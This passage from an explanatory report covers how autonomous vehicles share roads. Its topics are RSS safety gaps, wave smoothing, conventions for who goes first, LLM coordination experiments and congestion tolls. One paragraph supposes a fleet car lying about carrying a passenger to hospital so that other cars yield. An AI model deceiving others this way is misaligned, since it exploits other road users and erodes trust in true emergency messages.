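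Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a car using this formula never hits the one in front by dividing its trip into episodes. Whenever the gap falls below the minimum, the car has ρ seconds to respond, and then it must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula guarantees that it won't touch the front car before then. The next episode therefore also begins from a safe gap, and the argument repeats for the whole trip. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this part of RSS, for driving forwards and backwards along a lane, with a program that verifies proofs.

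The proof is simple partly because the duty falls on the rear car alone. If the front car also had to speed up for a car approaching fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once. Under RSS, a car can work out the limit each neighbouring car imposes separately and then obey the strictest one.

The proof doesn't protect against sensor failures, because a car can't keep the right distance from a vehicle it doesn't detect. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS more as a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than as a method of driving safely.

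RSS also permits some assertiveness. An AV changing lanes may make the driver behind slow down, within limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which a car could change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust, but rejected it because an AV that followed it would block traffic in most societies. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what people in a particular place accept.

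RSS also does not protect an AV from people who take advantage of it. Under the right-of-way rule, the car must yield to someone who takes its turn, and if a driver cuts in front, it must slow until the gap is safe again. With assumed braking of 4 m/s², the car also leaves more room than most drivers around it, which encourages them to cut in on a busy road. Its gap is about 2 seconds at 20 m/s, whereas Chen and colleagues assumed that human drivers leave 1.5 seconds.

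### Who chooses the numbers

A company that sets its own parameters has a reason to overestimate how hard its cars can brake. In the example, assuming 6 m/s² instead of 4 almost halves the gap. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², in the worst case it hits the stationary car in front at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). The crash hurts passengers in both cars, although only the rear car's company chose the gap.

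If the rear car must allow for the one in front stopping instantly, the minimum gap grows to 65 metres and capacity falls to about 1,020 cars an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because these determine what every driver may assume about the others. They suggest different values for human and automated driving and for wet or icy roads. A common value seems right for B, since the braking ability of the car ahead is unknown. The case for a common b is weaker, because a company that fits better brakes would gain nothing from them. A regulator could let companies claim a higher b if they prove it in braking tests, including on wet roads.

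The standards body IEEE addressed part of the problem in 2022 with IEEE 2846, which defines the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. This makes different companies' safety models easier to compare. However, the standard doesn't fix the values of these assumptions, so a company can still choose numbers that suit it.

Following distance is one of many rules that cars have to obey, and these rules can conflict. In Ludwick's example, a delivery truck blocks the lane beside a double yellow line. A driver shouldn't cross the line, but shouldn't obstruct traffic either. Most people drive around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too.

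In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed writing such choices down in what they called a rulebook. Each rule scores a planned path by how badly the path breaks it, and the rulebook ranks the rules. The AV compares possible paths on the most important rule first, and considers a lower rule only to choose between paths that do equally well on the higher ones. Suppose the ranking is to avoid collisions, then to keep traffic moving, then to stay on one's own side of the line. The AV waits behind the truck if a car is coming the other way, and crosses the line if the road is clear. With the last two rules reversed, it stays behind the truck until the driver comes back, even if the road is clear.

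A drawback of strict ranking is that the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. If "keep traffic moving" ranked above every courtesy, an AV would cut off ten drivers to save its followers one second. Designers can soften this by ignoring trivial violations, but then they have to decide which violations are trivial. A published rulebook would at least let outsiders see whether a company had put its own passengers' progress above other people's comfort, which they now have to infer from how the cars behave.

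### Smoothing stop-and-go waves

Leaving more than the minimum gap sometimes helps everybody behind. In dense traffic, one driver slows a little, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and a few cars further back somebody stops. The jam then travels backwards along the road. This can happen without an accident or bottleneck.

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues tested whether a single car could end stop-and-go waves. They put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres long and told the drivers to follow the car ahead and concentrate on catching up if a gap opened. A wave formed within three minutes in every experiment. The researchers then changed how only one of the cars drove.

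The controlled car was meant to hold the average speed of the traffic. If the car ahead alternates between ten seconds at 10 m/s and ten at 5 m/s, the gap in front of a car holding 7.5 m/s grows by 25 metres and then shrinks by 25 metres. That car covers the same distance without braking, and the cars behind it don't brake either. In one experiment an observer chose the speed and a computer held it, in another a trained human driver held it instead, and in a third the computer both estimated and held the speed. The table compares the best period under control with the first period that had a wave.

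| Change in | Computer, observer's speed | Trained driver | Computer, own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed | −80.8% | −49.5% | −54.7% |
| Fuel use | −42.5% | −22.1% | −28.1% |
| Excessive braking | −98.6% | −76.2% | −74.4% |
| Cars per hour | +14.1% | +9.8% | −2.5% |

Fuel use and braking fell in all three experiments, and in the first one the wave came back after the driver took over again. The evidence that the controller increased traffic flow is weaker. In the first experiment, flow was 2,133 cars an hour after the researchers switched the controller off, slightly more than the 2,085 during the controller's best period. Something besides the controller must have contributed to the increase, perhaps drivers getting used to the track and going faster.

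The controlled car also had to drive at the right speed. When the researchers raised its speed from 7.5 to 8 m/s, just above what the traffic could sustain, waves returned. The setting was favourable because nobody could change lanes to take the gap.

### The motorway test

In November 2022, a group of universities called the CIRCLES Consortium put 100 specially equipped cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the cars worked. They were ordinary Nissans, Cadillacs and Toyotas, and the automation controlled only their speed, through or in place of the factory cruise control. A central computer estimated the traffic ahead and sent each car a target speed, and the car's own software decided how closely to follow it. The traffic data the researchers bought could be three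 to five minutes old, and sometimes ten, so they combined it with reports that the cars sent every second. Some of the cars ran controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which are described in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024).

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports how traffic behaved around one car running a mathematically derived controller. The controller continuously calculates three limits on acceleration and applies the lowest. The first keeps the car near its target speed, and the second is based on a prediction of what the car ahead will do. The third prevents a collision even if the car ahead brakes to a halt. It uses the same reasoning as RSS, but with a fixed safety distance instead of the response time.

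Roadside cameras tracked every vehicle on the stretch. Speeds varied half as much over the 1.4 kilometres behind the controlled car as they did in front of it. The reduction was greatest in the nearest 200 to 400 metres, and oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back.

This is good evidence that the idea can work outside a test track, in four lanes of ordinary traffic. But the result comes from one car in one lane during one rush hour. The comparison is between traffic ahead of the car and traffic behind it, which might have differed anyway. Hayat and colleagues show that the lane also looked smoother than its neighbours, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

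The project's own page, Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*, goes further and says the experiment showed that automated cars making up about 5 percent of traffic can smooth waves and save fuel for everyone. Hayat and colleagues had expected the equipped cars to make up only 1 to 3 percent, and they measured variation in speed. Benjamin Seibold, one of the project's leaders, was more careful in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), where he said that such cars would not eliminate congestion but would make rides steadier and save fuel.

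The time smoothing could save seems to vary from day to day. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) fitted a traffic model to 5.6 kilometres of the same motorway and calculated how much time controlling speeds would save on eight congested days. The calculated savings ranged from half a minute to two minutes per vehicle. Control did not reliably help most on days with long delays, so an operator couldn't just switch smoothing on whenever traffic was bad.

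### Who pays for the gap

Smoother traffic is a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they helped provide it, and one person's benefit takes nothing from another's. As Seibold said, the benefits go to all vehicles on the road. Passengers in the car that leaves the gap bear the disadvantage, because they watch other drivers move into it.

A rough calculation shows why a company might not bother. If cars in dense traffic are 20 metres apart, the 600 metres that Hayat and colleagues observed hold about 30 cars. Suppose each of them gains the equivalent of 2 seconds in fuel and comfort, while cut-ins cost the smoothing car 20 seconds. The total benefit is 60 seconds, three times the cost. But an operator with 10 percent of the traffic owns only three of the 30 cars and recovers 6 seconds. On these figures, leaving the gap pays only for a company with more than a third of the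 traffic. (Its own passenger also gets a smoother ride, which would lower the threshold somewhat.)

The trained driver on the ring road roughly halved the variation in speed without any automation, so drivers could have been smoothing traffic for decades, but they have had little reason to. Lee and colleagues observe that commercial cruise control is designed mostly for safety and the driver's comfort rather than for the efficiency of the whole road. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation sponsored the Nashville experiment, according to *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, so taxpayers bore part of the cost. A fleet operator that ran the same software at its own expense would also make the ride smoother for its rivals' passengers, without being paid for it.

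## Conventions for who goes first

A car that leaves a generous gap helps everyone behind it, whatever the other drivers do. But when two cars both give way, neither moves. Even if both want to help, they still have to settle who goes first.

### Two polite cars

Two AVs arrive at the same moment at opposite ends of a street where parked vans leave room for only one. Each can go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the one that goes loses nothing and the one that yields loses 1 for the time it spends waiting. If both yield, they block each other for a while and lose 3 each. If both go, they crash and lose 50 each. The table gives one car's payoff.

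| | Other car goes | Other car yields |
|---|---|---|
| This car goes | −50 | 0 |
| This car yields | −1 | −3 |

Either car can go first, but if both run the same software and their positions mirror each other, they can only act differently by chance. Suppose each goes with probability p. Going has an expected loss of 50p, because it does harm only if the other car goes too. Yielding has an expected loss of p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. In equilibrium the two losses must be equal, since otherwise both cars would choose the action with the lower loss. So 50p = 3 − 2p, and p is 3/52, or about 6 percent.

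Both cars therefore wait in (49/52)² of encounters, or 89 percent, and they collide in (3/52)², or 0.3 percent. In the remaining 11 percent, one passes while the other waits. Each car loses 2.9 on average, nearly three times what a car loses by waiting while the other passes.

Programming each car to minimize their combined loss instead of its own hardly helps. The best they can do without a convention is for each to go with probability 5/104, slightly less often than before. Both then wait in 91 percent of encounters, and the combined loss falls from 5.77 to 5.76.

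On a real street, cars that both waited would try again. With the same odds each time, they would need about nine attempts on average, and about 3 percent of encounters would end in a crash. (Real cars can brake when they see the other one start to move, so they should crash less often than this.)

If both cars follow a rule, such as the northbound car going first, the standoffs and crashes disappear. The northbound car loses nothing and the southbound car loses 1. Neither car gains by breaking the rule, because the northbound car would lose 3 by yielding and the southbound car would lose 50 by going. Unlike a toll, the rule needs no outside enforcement once everybody expects it to be followed. Even a car that always had to yield would be better off with the rule than without it.

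A tie-breaking rule has to give the two cars different instructions, based on something both can observe. "Let the other car go first" gives them the same instruction, so both wait. "Whoever arrives first goes first" fails if they arrive so close together that each measures itself as second. "Give way to the car on your right" works for two cars at a crossroads, but if four arrive at once, each has a car on its right, so all four wait. A traffic light avoids these problems, and so would an auction in which cars pay to go first.

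### Where conventions come from

Designers can impose a convention in advance. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed this for machines in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992). A social law forbids certain actions in certain situations. It is useful if it prevents conflicts and still lets every agent reach its goals, which rules out forbidding everyone to move. In their example of robots on a grid, one law sends all the robots around a single one-way circuit. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to travel around most of the grid to reach a spot next to it. A more elaborate law also prevents collisions and allows much shorter trips. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is computationally hard in general.

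A program can also derive rules from simulated conflicts, as Javier Morales and colleagues showed in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (2013). When two cars collide at their simulated junction, the program proposes a rule that would have made one of them stop in that situation. It then tests the rule on later traffic, in which some cars occasionally break it. The program drops the rule as ineffective if cars collide too often while obeying it, or as unnecessary if they too often break it without colliding.

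Driving conventions can emerge without anyone writing them. In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2021), Pal and colleagues trained simulated drivers to reach their destinations quickly without colliding. The drivers learned seven familiar habits, including keeping to lanes and obeying traffic signals. Crowded roads and imperfect perception contributed most to these habits. This makes sense because a driver with a perfect view of a nearly empty road can steer around the others, whereas one who can't see them clearly benefits from knowing where they are likely to be.

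Emergent conventions can also change. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which learning agents established conventions and later switched between them, even when doing so somewhat hindered their own goals.

Apple ran the largest experiment of this kind in driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic, in which copies of the policy drove all the cars. They used no recordings of human drivers, yet they judged the policy's driving realistic. The policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

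### Copies and strangers

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. Cross-play means pairing agents that trained separately. Agents that succeed in self-play may still fail in cross-play, because each group may have settled on a different convention.

Suppose fleet A has learned that the northbound car goes first and fleet B has learned that the southbound car does. Within each fleet, every encounter goes perfectly. But when a northbound A car meets a southbound B car, both go and they crash, and when a southbound A car meets a northbound B car, both yield. If the two cases are equally common, each car loses 26.5 on average, about nine times as much as cars with no convention, because those enter the gap cautiously. A fleet can therefore score perfectly in self-play and still be dangerous when it meets another fleet. Fleets also need more than one convention. If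 two fleets each settle three such questions at random, they agree on all three only one time in eight.

Some of the merging experiments showed signs of this problem. Separate training runs produced different crossing orders, and Tang's learned cars collided more often when driving among cars with hand-written rules than among cars like themselves.

An early study, *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022), looked for coordination problems between strangers in driving and reported that there didn't appear to be any "at this level of agent capability". Its simulator uses 134,453 short traffic recordings made by Waymo's cars. Each simulated driver sees only a 120-degree cone reaching 80 metres and has eight seconds to get where the recorded driver went.

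That qualification matters because the agents were far from human ability and struggled with scenes that required much interaction. Agents that haven't learned to coordinate have few conventions that could conflict. Each scene also began with a second of recorded human driving, which may sometimes have settled who would go first before the agents took over. The result describes the agents of 2022 and doesn't show whether better ones would coordinate with strangers.

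Apple's policy is better evidence that self-play can prepare a car for traffic it hasn't trained with. It outperformed earlier systems on three driving benchmarks with such traffic. During training, the researchers varied how much weight each copy of the policy gave to factors such as comfort, so the copies drove differently, which may have kept the policy from depending on one kind of partner. But where a benchmark replays recorded cars, those cars follow their old paths whatever the AV does, so the AV can learn to fit in with them but can't get into a standoff in which each car waits for the other. We would learn more by pairing Apple's policy with one that another company had trained the same way.

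### An ambulance between two sets of rules

Hammond and colleagues tried cross-play with large language models. They tuned one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. In each run, the two models controlled cars on a two-lane road with an ambulance coming up behind. Another model described the simulated scene in words, and each tuned model responded with an action, such as moving to the right lane. A run failed if the two actions blocked the ambulance.

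The mixed pair failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5 percent), compared with 2 of 40 (5 percent) for two untuned models. That difference is far too large to be luck, but with only 40 runs, the mixed pair's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 88 percent.

These results fit the example of the two fleets, since each model had learned a workable rule and the pair did worse than models without special training. However, Hammond and colleagues give no failure rate for two models tuned on the same country's rules. Without it, we can't tell how much of the increase in failures came from the conflicting rules and how much from the tuning, which might have made the models worse at the task in general.

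They describe the experiment as simple and warn that it may not reflect real cases with complex sensors and continuous control. The mismatch is also artificial, because a company can easily program its cars with the rules of the country where they drive. Cars from two companies in the same city are more likely to clash over habits that no law specifies, such as how long to wait before going when someone else doesn't take their turn.

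### Newer models in a narrow tunnel

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a stranger without prior practice or discussion. One task, the narrow tunnel, imitates a standoff between two Waymo taxis.

The tunnel is five tiles long, and its middle tile holds only one agent. The two agents start at opposite ends and have to swap places, losing a point each turn until they do. Each turn, both choose at the same time to move left, move right or stay. If both try to enter the middle tile, neither moves. The quickest solution takes six turns, with one agent waiting next to the middle tile while the other comes through.

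Hayler and colleagues had the models either choose each move during the game or write a program for both players beforehand. They could then pair half of one program with half of another. Writing the program beforehand is more like a company finishing its software before its cars meet other road users. A run counted as a failure if the agents lost 20 points or more.

| Pairing in the narrow tunnel | Failures (%) |
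|---|---|
| Model choosing moves, paired with itself | 0 (Grok 4.1 Fast), 2 (GPT-5.2) |
| Two halves of the same program | 7 |
| Programs that one model wrote separately | 20 |
| Programs by different models | 17 |
| Programs by different models, with shared principles | 11 |

The programs did best with the partner they were written for, and coming from the same model gave them no clear advantage. Claude Opus 4.5's programs never failed when their own two halves played together, but they failed about two thirds of the time when paired with programs the same model had written separately. That figure comes from only three pairs of programs, so it is very uncertain. If it holds up, two versions of one company's software could also clash.

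Every model receives a short text of shared principles. It warns against signals that could just as well mean the opposite, and against divisions of roles that could just as well be reversed. Rival companies could agree on such a text without revealing their software. In the tunnel, the improvement from 17 to 11 percent is within the margin of error. One reason may be that the agents can't solve the tunnel without roles, and either agent could take either role.

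The principles worked much better in a guessing game. One player sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off for the other, who is behind a wall and must guess the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can instead give up 5 points to remove the wall, which guarantees the pair a net gain of 5.

Nothing in the game establishes which animal the light stands for. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that there was no reason to prefer either meaning, then used the light for the cat. GPT-5.2's reasoning treated the dog as the natural meaning. Programs by different models failed in 51 percent of games without the principles and 1 percent with them. The failure rate fell mostly because the programs paid to remove the wall.

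AVs usually play safe by stopping, but this doesn't help if the other car stops too. Hayler and colleagues found this problem in a task with a fragile bridge, which collapses if two agents are on it for more than one turn in a row. When Grok 4.1 Fast played with itself, it failed in 14 percent of games, and the average score implies that the bridge collapsed in all of these. The scores imply that the bridge never collapsed with the principles, but the failure rate rose to 30 percent because each agent waited for the other to cross first. Hayler and colleagues prefer a standoff to a collapse. The payoffs in the two-car game also favor a standoff, since each car loses 3 in a standoff and 50 in a crash.

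An automatic search for better principles produced a single sentence advising agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one particular reason. A car that stops well to one side of a gap follows this advice better than one that stops in the middle and flashes its lights. The generated sentence improved Grok's results compared with the hand-written text, and gains for other models were modest.

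Stronger models did not always do better. In the guessing game, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall when it reasoned briefly but removed it 74 percent of the time when it reasoned at length. However, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

None of these experiments tested the software that drives AVs on public roads. The models received a description in words and picked from a few actions, whereas driving software tracks other cars continuously and can edge forward and back off again. Hayler and colleagues argue that success on their tasks is necessary but not sufficient for real-world coordination. It is doubtful that it's necessary for driving, because a system that can't solve a puzzle about cats may still handle a narrow street well if its engineers gave it a rule for doing so. The results would be more directly relevant if a company let language models write its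 navigation programs.

### How people settle it

Pedestrians and drivers usually decide who goes first without speaking. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a keyboard game to study how this happens. In each round, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car on paths that cross. Both start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed, and the first to cross gets 50 more. After a collision, the driver ends the round with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150. The researchers recorded 3,456 rounds between 96 people and compared successful rounds with failed ones.

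In the best rounds, it became clear early who would go first. To measure this, Yang and colleagues trained a network to estimate the probabilities that the pedestrian would cross first, that the car would, and that they would collide. They calculated the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p, which is high when the outcome is uncertain. Three equally likely outcomes give 1.58, while probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent give 0.54. Entropy fell quickly in good rounds and stayed high until late in rounds that ended in a collision.

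The players' social value orientations also tended to add up to 90 degrees in good rounds. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that one player claimed priority and the other yielded. The sum alone doesn't establish this, because two players at 45 degrees each would give the same total. The researchers infer the angles from how fast the players move, which may not reflect how much the players care about each other.

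Finally, the player who started closer to the crossing point or at a higher speed was more likely to go first. When neither had a visible advantage, the car usually went first.

Yang and colleagues wrote these three patterns into instructions for language models. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained a small network to copy one model's decisions, and 24 new people played with it. These pairs scored nearly four times as high as people paired with a program based on the same model without the instructions, and 43 percent higher than pairs of people. But a version whose instructions put avoiding collisions first also beat the human pairs, by about 28 percent. The game punishes collisions heavily, and the three patterns added 12 percent to that version's score, so most of the advantage over people could have come from caution alone.

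The visible advantages mattered most when the program played with a copy of itself. Versions without that instruction scored consistently lower, because nothing led two identical programs to take different roles. The two-car game needs a tie-breaking rule such as "whoever is closer goes first", which human drivers already seem to follow. An AV that followed it too would be easier for strangers to predict than one that had learned its habit only by playing with copies of itself.

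The rule doesn't settle who goes first when the car and the pedestrian are equally close and equally fast. The program then lets the car move more boldly because its penalty for a collision is smaller. On a street, that would favour whoever can do more harm, even at a crosswalk where the pedestrian has priority. It also wouldn't settle who goes first between two identical cars, because their penalties would be the same.

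The researchers also trained programs to imitate the human players directly. One trained only on the best rounds did worse than those trained on a wider range, apparently because the best rounds included no examples of people recovering from a bad start. A company that trains its cars only on smooth driving could run into the same problem.

### Negotiating by message

Cars that can talk to each other may not need to guess who will go first. In *CoopReflect*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models drive simulated cars and exchange messages in plain English every half second. The cars used these messages to warn each other of hazards that another car couldn't see and to negotiate who would go first. Because the messages are in English, human drivers could eventually take part too.

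The models coordinated poorly when they relied only on their own reasoning. Cui and colleagues therefore had them debrief each time they failed to cooperate. One model proposed a strategy for everyone and the others commented in turn. Each then wrote a summary, which became part of its instructions for later drives. Cui and colleagues report that this produced clearer messages and better cooperation.

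The large models were also too slow. They took about ten seconds to decide, and a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres in that time. The researchers trained a smaller model on what the large ones had learned, and it decided in less than half a second, in which the car travels less than 10 metres.

Cars that can send messages still need a convention for who goes first. In this system, a message reaches the other cars only at the next step, so two cars can each tell the other to go first at the same moment, and then both decide to go. Hammond and colleagues suggest that one agent could announce what it will do and the others could adapt, but then the agents have to know which of them makes the announcement. The debriefings avoid this problem by using a convention of their own, a fixed speaking order.

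Announcements also work best between agents that want the same thing, since they have no reason to lie. Cui and colleagues trained their cars to maximize the group's total reward. Rival fleets both want to avoid a crash, but their interests otherwise differ. In the two-car game, a car that persuades the other to yield saves 1, so its owner would gain if it falsely claimed to be carrying a passenger to hospital. If such claims became common, other companies' cars would learn to ignore even the true ones. The debriefings also let the cars practise together and agree on a strategy, which cars from different companies would not have done before they first met.

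## Tolls and rewards that count the delay imposed on others

Charging drivers for the delay they cause others is the classic way to keep some of them off an overcrowded road, which a rule about who goes first can't do. A fleet operator can also apply the charge without collecting money, by making it a penalty in the reward used to train its cars.

### The toll on Pigou's two roads

The marginal cost of a trip is the extra travel time it causes all other vehicles. If x cars use a road and one more car lengthens each trip by t′(x), the marginal cost is x × t′(x). Pigou's fast road takes x hours when it carries a fraction x of the traffic, so the marginal cost there is x hours. At the optimum, x is 1/2, so the toll is worth half an hour, or €10 for drivers who value an hour at €20.

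With this toll, travel time plus toll is x + 0.5 on the fast road and 1 on the slow road. Drivers move to the fast road until the two totals are equal, at x = 1/2, and the average trip time falls from 1 hour to 0.75 hours.

The toll alone leaves drivers no better off. Those on the fast road spend half an hour driving and pay a toll equivalent to another half hour, so everyone still bears a cost of 1. The whole gain is the toll revenue, which benefits drivers only if the city returns it or spends it on something they value. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) cites a proof that whenever delay grows linearly with traffic, marginal-cost tolls bring no improvement if tolls count as a cost to society.

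The formula also assumes that everyone values time equally. Suppose a fifth of drivers value an hour at €40 and the rest at €10, for an average of €16. A toll equal to half an hour at the average value would be €8. Only the hurried fifth would pay it, and the average trip would take 0.84 hours. A toll of €5 would produce the even split, but to find that toll, the city has to know how drivers' values are distributed.

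### Why fleets should pay less

A fleet operator already bears the delay that its cars cause one another, so the toll should cover only the delay to everyone else. Take n equal companies that own all the cars on Pigou's roads, and let y be the traffic each puts on the fast road. Without a toll, each company adds cars until x + y = 1. A toll of τ hours per car changes this to

x + y + τ = 1.

Since y is x/n, the share of traffic on the fast road is

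x = (1 − τ) × n/(n + 1).

Setting x to 1/2 gives the right toll:

τ = 1/2 − 1/(2n).

The table compares trip times without a toll and with the standard toll of 0.5.

| Equal fleets | Right toll (hours) | Average trip, no toll | Average trip, toll of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.813 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.813 | 0.766 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.917 | 0.752 |
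| Independent drivers | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

Without a toll, two fleets put two thirds of the traffic on the fast road, though an even split would minimize average travel time. The standard toll of 0.5 cuts that share to one third, which is equally far from the optimum, so the average trip takes 0.778 hours with or without the toll. The toll lengthens the average trip when a single fleet controls all the traffic, because that fleet would split it evenly without a toll. With three or more fleets, the toll still moves too much traffic off the fast road but shortens the average trip. With ten, the overcorrection adds very little travel time.

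The charge is harder to set when companies differ in size. If each pays only for the delay to other companies' passengers, a company with a share s of the traffic owes (1 − s)/2 hours per car. In a market split 60-20-20, the large company would pay 0.2 hours per car and each small one 0.4, and the small companies would surely object. A common toll of 1/3 hour also puts half the traffic on the fast road, but each company then sends the same number of cars there, so the large company's passengers travel for 0.86 hours on average and the others for 0.58.

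Cities don't know exactly how delay depends on traffic. *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (2014) gives a method for setting tolls without this knowledge. The city sets trial tolls, observes where the traffic settles, and adjusts the tolls. The method also works for companies that divide their cars among routes, provided that suitable tolls exist and each set of trial tolls leads to only one equilibrium. The number of trials is polynomial in the size of the problem, but each trial requires waiting for the city's traffic to settle.

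Tolls can fail in another way when there are only a few cars. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) sets the marginal-cost toll on a road with x cars at (x − 1) × (t(x) − t(x − 1)), the delay one car causes the other x − 1. No car can then gain from a switch that would raise total travel time, but traffic can still get stuck in a poor arrangement that only improves if two cars switch together. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) found that the worst equilibrium under these tolls can be further from the optimum than the worst one without any toll. On a given network, the problem shrinks as the number of cars grows.

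### Different tolls for AVs and human-driven cars

A car that takes up less road causes less delay and should pay less. Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *Pricing Traffic Networks with Mixed Vehicle Autonomy*, assume that delay on a road depends on

h/m + a/M,

where h and a are the flows of human-driven cars and AVs, m is the road's capacity if people drive all the cars, and M is its capacity if all the cars are AVs. If M is three times m, an AV adds a third as much delay as a human-driven car, and its marginal-cost toll is a third as high. Mehr and Horowitz prove that when this ratio is the same on every road, charging each kind of car its own toll brings total travel time to the minimum at every equilibrium.

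Charging the two kinds of car the same toll would be simpler, because there would be no need to tell them apart. In an example with four roads and two destinations, the best common toll gives a total delay of 195.6, about 1 percent above the lowest possible 193.5. That increase may be worth accepting.

The loss can be much larger when the space ratio varies between roads. In the earlier example with two equilibria, trips take 1 unit of time if each kind of car uses the road where it takes up half as much space as the other kind, and 2 units if each uses the other road. The two roads mirror each other, so charging the same toll on both changes nothing. Tolls could instead differ between the roads but stay the same for both kinds of car. By a formula in *The Role of Differentiation in Tolling of Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar and Pedarsani, 2021), the best such tolls cut the average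 trip in the worse equilibrium only from 2 units to 1.96. *Optimal Tolling for Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2019) found that tolls common to all cars can fall short of the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor.

Charging the two kinds of car different tolls solves the problem. On each road, the kind that takes up more space pays 2 and the other kind pays 1. In the worse equilibrium, every car then spends 2 units of time and pays a toll of 2, but would pay 1 on the other road. Cars switch until each kind is on the road where its toll is lower. Lazar and Pedarsani prove that such tolls make every equilibrium optimal on any network where delay grows linearly with traffic, even if the space ratio varies.

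On parallel roads, the tolls for the two kinds of car need to differ only slightly. Both roads take equally long in the worse equilibrium, so a one-cent discount is enough reason to switch. Lazar and Pedarsani suggest that a city could create the difference with random gifts to some drivers. Software that compares routes to the cent might respond to such a small difference, but people who stay on a detour after their usual road reopens probably wouldn't.

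These tolls are fixed, and to calculate them the city has to know the demand for every trip and the best routing of the whole network. The city could instead update each road's toll based on its current traffic. But with two kinds of car, traffic may then settle into a pattern that no small shift improves, although a complete rearrangement would. If one kind of car takes up four times as much space as the other on some road, total travel time under updated tolls can still be a third above the optimum.

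Separate tolls may also be unfair, because human drivers would usually pay more than AV passengers, who may be richer. The toll system must identify each passing car's type, which Lazar and Pedarsani list as a privacy concern.

### The toll as a training reward

An AV that learns its routes by trial and reward can take the toll into account without paying it. Psarou and colleagues give each AV the reward

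r = −e − βm,

where e is the AV's own travel time and m is the delay it causes everyone else. To find m, they run the day's traffic again without that AV, keep everyone else's routes the same, and add up how much the other trips change. The weight β sets how much this delay counts. At β = 0 the AV is selfish. At β = 1 the penalty equals the full marginal-cost toll, and switching routes raises the AV's reward by exactly as much as it lowers total travel time.

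*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* tested a version of this reward with ten AVs and twelve human drivers on the small network described earlier, where cars on the shorter route must give way. On one day, removing a single AV from the longer route would have saved an AV on the shorter route 21 seconds. A selfish car's reward does not include that delay. The table gives average travel times in seconds after training with three standard algorithms.

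| Algorithm | AVs, selfish | AVs, social | Human drivers, selfish AVs | Human drivers, social AVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 51.1 |
| IDQN | 64.1 | 59.2 | 70.3 | 51.7 |

With UCB and MAPPO, the AVs came close to the best solution after about 100 simulated days. Everyone gained, but on this network the best route for each AV is also the best for the others. The extra term made that route easier to learn without requiring anyone to give anything up.

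The paper claims that the reward leaves the equilibria unchanged. The researchers checked this for all 1,024 combinations of the ten AVs' routes and offer a proof that they expect to extend to larger networks. The proof assumes that any switch that shortens an AV's own trip also helps the others. This assumption is false on Pigou's roads, where the toll is meant to move the equilibrium.

On the road network of Saint-Arnoult, where individual and common interests diverge, the gains were tiny. Ten of 111 travellers used AVs. With the social reward, total travel time fell by 5 seconds out of about 27,500, or 0.02 percent. The AVs together saved 7 seconds, nearly all of it on one car's trip, while the human drivers lost about 2 seconds. Six of the ten AVs had shorter trips and four had longer ones. The published version gives the same totals. These results are weak evidence either way because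 the differences are so small and there was so little training.

### Ingolstadt and Provins

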